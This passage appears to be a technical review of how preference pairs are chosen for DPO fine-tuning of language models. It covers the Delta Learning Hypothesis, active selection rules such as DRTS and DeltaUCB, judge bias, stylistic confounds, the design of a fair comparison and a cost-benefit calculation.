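DRTS and DeltaUCB draw on *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if neither is better than what it already writes. More precisely, the hypothesis is that for some natural pairs, fine-tuning on the preferred response alone would not help, but preference training teaches the model to write better responses than the preferred one.

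Their simplest test defined the "quality" of a response as its number of sections with bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 such sections on average. Fine-tuning on responses with three sections lowered this to 4.4. DPO that preferred three sections to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1, and pairing responses with equal numbers of sections left it almost unchanged. The model had learned the direction of the difference and extrapolated far beyond the data. Such extrapolation is useful if the preferred responses are more accurate, but with headings it produced absurd results.

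Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier. Suppose the best possible model points in some direction, and two weak teachers have alignments of only 0.3 and 0.1 with that direction. Moving the student towards the first teacher and away from the second gives a net push of 0.2 in that direction. The teachers' other errors also push the student, but in a space with many dimensions they are mostly unrelated to the student's own errors. The student can therefore improve even if its alignment is already 0.8, provided training stops before the teachers' errors outweigh this gain.

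At full scale, training an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model to prefer the responses of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those of a Qwen model half that size raised its average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the official Tulu 3 preference data, which used responses from much larger models and labels from GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0. The Qwen pairs were labeled on the assumption that the larger Qwen model's response was better, which matched GPT-4o's judgment 80.5% of the time.

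The next experiment used 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the score gap grew to about 0.55 points out of 5, then levelled off. In ActiveUltraFeedback, random pairs already had a gap of 0.96, yet larger gaps still helped a great deal, and results levelled off at a gap of 1.6 or less. The two studies used different judges, so their scales may not match, and developers should not treat 0.55 as a universal target.

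Training on some pairs did harm even though the chosen response was better than the rejected one. When the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, the Tulu model became worse than it was before training. Both responses in these pairs became less likely, and Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was teaching the model to avoid answers better than its own.

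### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies disagree even though both tested methods that look for large quality gaps. The method that Oh and colleagues tested measures these gaps with the implicit reward of the model in training, which is zero for every response at the start and often wrong later. DRTS and DeltaUCB rely on an ensemble that starts from a strong reward model, which had already learned from many preference labels that are not counted in the budget.

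The candidates matter at least as much. Two samples from one model are often about equally good, so no rule can find a large gap between them. Thirty models of very different sizes nearly always produce a good answer and a bad one. Melikidze and colleagues tested DRTS with smaller pools:

| Models in the pool | DPO gain |
|---|---|
| All 30 | +0.112 |
| 15 largest | +0.017 |
| 15 smallest | +0.073 |
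| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 |

With only the 15 largest models, DRTS gained less than random choice did from the full pool. The experiment did not test random choice from the smaller pools, which would have been a useful comparison.

ActiveUltraFeedback lacks a benefit of on-policy training because its responses come from other models and the policy trains only once, on the finished dataset. Oh and colleagues suggest that fresh responses from a capable model are already close to what it needs to learn from, so selection adds little. This is plausible, but their experiments do not isolate this effect because they never tested the active method with a more varied pool.

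The advantage of choosing pairs also depends on the training method. With identity preference optimisation, random pairs gave a gain of 0.123, compared with 0.158 for DRTS and 0.126 for DeltaUCB, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.011. With SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference policy, the gains were 0.166, 0.181 and 0.175, and the standard deviation was 0.015. DeltaUCB's lead over random pairs is smaller than the standard deviation in both cases, and DRTS's lead is convincing only with identity preference optimisation. Large gaps within pairs may compensate for a weakness that DPO in particular has with ordinary pairs.

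Finally, the scores measure different things. Oh and colleagues reported win rates, which are higher for models that agree more with the training judge, and used benchmarks mainly to check for damage. Melikidze and colleagues combined chat quality with truthfulness, mathematics and following instructions, but the advantage of choosing pairs was still uneven. In the five-seed rerun, DRTS gained 0.025 on the instruction benchmark, no more than the 0.028 that random choice had gained in its single run.

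Neither study shows that active choice widens prompt coverage. ActiveUltraFeedback labels one pair for every prompt it receives, and Melikidze and colleagues leave prompt selection to future work. Oh and colleagues' method ranks prompts, but only within a fixed pool, and they did not test the trained models on kinds of request missing from that pool.

### Informative about the reward, useful for an update

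The poor result for InfoMax is less surprising if we distinguish using labels to estimate the reward accurately from using them to improve a policy with a limited number of DPO steps. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) frames active learning in terms of the first use.

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that in a model with fixed features, each DPO step moves the parameters along the pair's feature difference, towards the winner, in proportion to the pair's gradient weight. At the first update, this weight is one half for every pair, and *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that this is true even when the two responses differ greatly in quality.

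The gap does change how often the same response wins. If the judge prefers the first response with probability $p$, its victories push the weights one way and its defeats push them back, so the average first push is proportional to $p-\tfrac12$. The information about the reward is proportional to $p(1-p)$, as in optimal design. For three pairs with the same feature difference:

| Chance that the first response wins | Information weight, $p(1-p)$ | Average first push, $p - \tfrac12$ |
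|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.45 |

A toss-up is the most informative of the three for estimating the reward, but its labels cancel out, so on average they do not move the policy. A pair with an obvious winner moves the policy most, though it adds little to the estimate. DPO on obvious pairs is therefore an efficient way to move a policy in a direction the developer already knows is good.

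Once the policy has learned the obvious differences between responses, the weight on pairs that show them shrinks and closer comparisons become more useful. A reward model also has to rank close pairs correctly, which may be why InfoMax did reasonably well for reward models.

*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) compares two rules for building DPO pairs, using the same starting model, scoring model and training recipe. Each rule built 4,000 pairs from the same pool. The policy trained on one set hit the target 0.311 times per sampled answer, while the policy trained on the other hit it 0.134 times. The paper concludes that a score that works well for selecting answers may not work well for building DPO pairs.

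### Later results in 2026

In June, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, proposed judging a selection rule by the final policy instead of by the accuracy of the reward. They proved that, with $n$ labels, the policy's shortfall in the RLHF objective is proportional, within constant factors, to

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma^{-1}\big)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much the labelled pairs differ along each feature, $I$ measures how much the best policy's own responses vary along it, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Suppose the diagonal entries of $I$ are 4 for politeness and 1 for threats, and each labelled pair differs by one unit in only one of these features. Splitting the labels evenly, as an ordinary optimal design would, gives 4/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 10. Using two thirds of the labels for politeness gives 4/(2/3) + 1/(1/3) = 9,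 the lowest possible value.

This reserves labels for differences that affect what the policy writes, but it reduces coverage. Han and colleagues use the starting policy in place of the unknown best one, so if the starting policy almost never writes threats, the rule assigns few labels to them.

In their language model tests, the rule beat arbitrary pairs at completing film reviews with GPT-2-large, using 175 labels, and at dialogue with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using 80,400 and 96,480 labels. The comparison groups were the first reviews in the pool or other arbitrary pairs, and the models are old and small. The results support choosing pairs actively in roughly the setting where Muldrew and colleagues had already found it useful.

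In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that actively choosing pairs can bias the labels even when the judge is right on average, a risk that random choice largely avoids. Suppose a judge overstates people's preference for the friendly note by 10 points when it is the longer one and understates it by 10 points when it is the shorter one. If both cases are equally common, the errors cancel. If an active rule takes 90% of its pairs from the first case, the labels overstate the preference by an average of 8 points.

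The method estimates the judge's bias along with the human preference, and avoids pairs that cannot be used to distinguish the two. On Chatbot Arena data, across 17 judges, 15 budgets and 15 ways of splitting the data, it reduced the estimated policy shortfall by 29.1% compared with a similar design that did not account for the bias. The test used a simple policy calculated from the learned reward, not a newly trained language model.

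In October, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested rules like DeltaQwen, which always take the two responses from the same two models. If the larger model uses some stylistic feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller in a share $p_r$, anyone can guess the label from that feature alone with an accuracy of

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

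Suppose one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones. If the first uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the second in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen response 75% of the time, guessing at random when both or neither response has them. This holds however large the dataset is, so DPO can learn to favor bullet points instead of quality. When many models each supply both chosen and rejected responses, such differences tend to cancel, unless better models really do use more bullet points.

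Curci and colleagues found that a dataset with responses from many models and labels from a judge raised OLMo-2-1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Datasets from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Drawing the responses from more models helped most of the models they tested, even without a judge. These results fit DeltaQwen's poor reward model but conflict with its strong DPO results. Curci and colleagues trained different models and used a version of DPO that adjusts for length, and either difference might explain the conflict.

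None of these papers reruns the experiments of Oh and colleagues or Melikidze and colleagues, so both results still lack a direct replication.

### A fair test

A test that could settle the matter would change only the rule for choosing pairs:

1. **Prompts and candidates.** Every rule gets the same prompts and the same pool of responses. The experiment should include both a pool from the current model and a pool from many models, since this may decide the result.
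2. **Budget.** Every rule gets the same number of labels and updates. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, raising the minimum gap in ratings from 1 to 5 cut the dataset from 148,764 pairs to 1,815, so a filter can change the amount of training as well as its content.
3. **Baselines.** Besides random choice, the test needs a rule that takes the largest predicted gap and ignores uncertainty. None of the nine rules in ActiveUltraFeedback does this, so it is unclear whether the uncertainty estimates added anything to DRTS and DeltaUCB.
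4. **Judge.** A judge that had no part in labelling or tuning scores the final models, ideally with some human verdicts as a check.
5. **Capabilities.** Benchmarks and simple measures such as response length reveal collapses, which the developer reports as a count instead of hiding them in an average.
6. **Held-out groups.** Whole kinds of request, such as medical questions, stay out of training and appear only in the test. Otherwise the comparison says nothing about prompt coverage.

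Three runs per rule are too few to detect small differences. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, detecting a true difference of 2 points four times out of five takes about 35 runs of each rule. If it is 0.6 points, six runs of each are enough to detect a difference of 1 point. Comparing rates of rare failures takes even more runs, about 600 of each rule to distinguish a collapse rate of 7.4% from one of 3.7%, the rates suggested by Oh and colleagues' results.

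### When selection pays for itself

Even a selection rule that works may cost more than it saves. Melikidze and colleagues found that training with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better models than training on 60,000 random pairs. Suppose a developer can get equally good models from 10,000 chosen pairs with 30 candidate responses each or from 60,000 random pairs with two each. Let $g$ be the cost of generating a response and $L$ the cost of a label.

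| | Responses | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen pairs | 300,000 | 10,000 | 300,000 $g$ + 10,000 $L$ |
| Random pairs | 120,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 $g$ + 60,000 $L$ |

Choosing pairs requires 180,000 more responses than picking them at random but 50,000 fewer labels, so it saves money if a label costs more than 3.6 times as much as a response. If scoring a candidate to decide which pair to label costs $q$, a label must cost more than $3.6g + 6q$, where $g$ is the cost of a response.

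ActiveUltraFeedback reports that generating 30 responses to each of about 61,000 prompts took 600 GPU hours, or 1.2 seconds per response. Scoring them all with its judge took another 600 hours. A label requires two scores, so it takes about as much GPU time as generating two responses. Including the 32 hours for the selection loop raises the threshold only from 3.6 to about 3.9 responses per label. A label from this judge is below that threshold, so selection would use more computing time than it saved, not counting any savings in training. With human judges, selection would save money, because 3.9 responses cost less than half a cent at $3 per GPU hour and a human label costs more than that.

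The calculation depends heavily on how many random pairs the developer would really have labelled. If random choice had stopped improving after 20,000 pairs, selection would save only 10,000 labels while needing 260,000 more responses, so a label would have to cost 26 times as much as a response to break even. If the pool of ten models worked as well as the pool of 30, the chosen pairs would need only 100,000 responses, and selection would save on both generation and labels. If active choice needs as many labels as random choice, as in Oh and colleagues' experiments, it isn't worthwhile at any label price.
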